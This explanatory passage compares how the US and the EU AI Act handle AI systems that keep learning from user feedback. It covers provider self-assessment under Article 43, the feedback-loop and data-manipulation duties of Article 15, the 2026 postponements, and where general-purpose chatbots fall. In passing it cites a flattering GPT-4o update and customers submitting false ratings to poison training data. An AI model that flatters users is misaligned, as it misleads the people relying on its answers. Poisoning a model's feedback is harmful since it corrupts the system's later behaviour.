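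The US and EU differ mainly in who checks the plan. In the US, FDA staff review it. In the EU, Article 43 of the Act leaves the assessment to the provider for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. A company selling software that screens job applicants would therefore judge its own plan for future changes. Medical devices in the EU go through the existing device procedures instead, and Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how those procedures and the Act fit together when a device keeps learning.

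The Act also deals with two of the faults in an update loop. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, providers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a continually learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to manipulate training data. Providers may use backup plans to make a system robust, but Article 15 doesn't require them to keep an old checkpoint.

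Article 15 of the EU AI Act leaves some uncertainty about which feedback problems it covers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops broadly, as cases where a model's outputs change the data it later receives. Article 15 refers to "possibly biased outputs", and it is unclear whether a court would count flattery as bias. The article's general security duty concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", but someone who submits false ratings may be an ordinary customer using the buttons provided. The separate mention of data poisoning probably covers that customer, though a provider could dispute it.

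Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Article 43 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements covered by its assessments do not apply yet.

High-risk systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amended article gives no test for a significant change in design, so it is unclear whether a round of training on user feedback would count. The Act relies on monitoring after release for harms that develop slowly, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for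 monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

A general-purpose chatbot falls outside both sets of rules unless its maker intends it for a use they cover. The FDA's plans are for medical devices, so ordinary ChatGPT updates don't need one. In the EU, intended purpose includes what a provider writes in its instructions and advertising. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems don't let a provider avoid the rules merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. A chatbot sold for everyday writing and conversation would normally remain outside the high-risk rules, but the same model sold to rank job applicants would come under them. Other parts of the Act, such as the duty to mark AI-generated content, can still apply to both. An update like the flattering GPT-4o release would probably not have needed a new conformity assessment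 even if all the high-risk rules had been in force.
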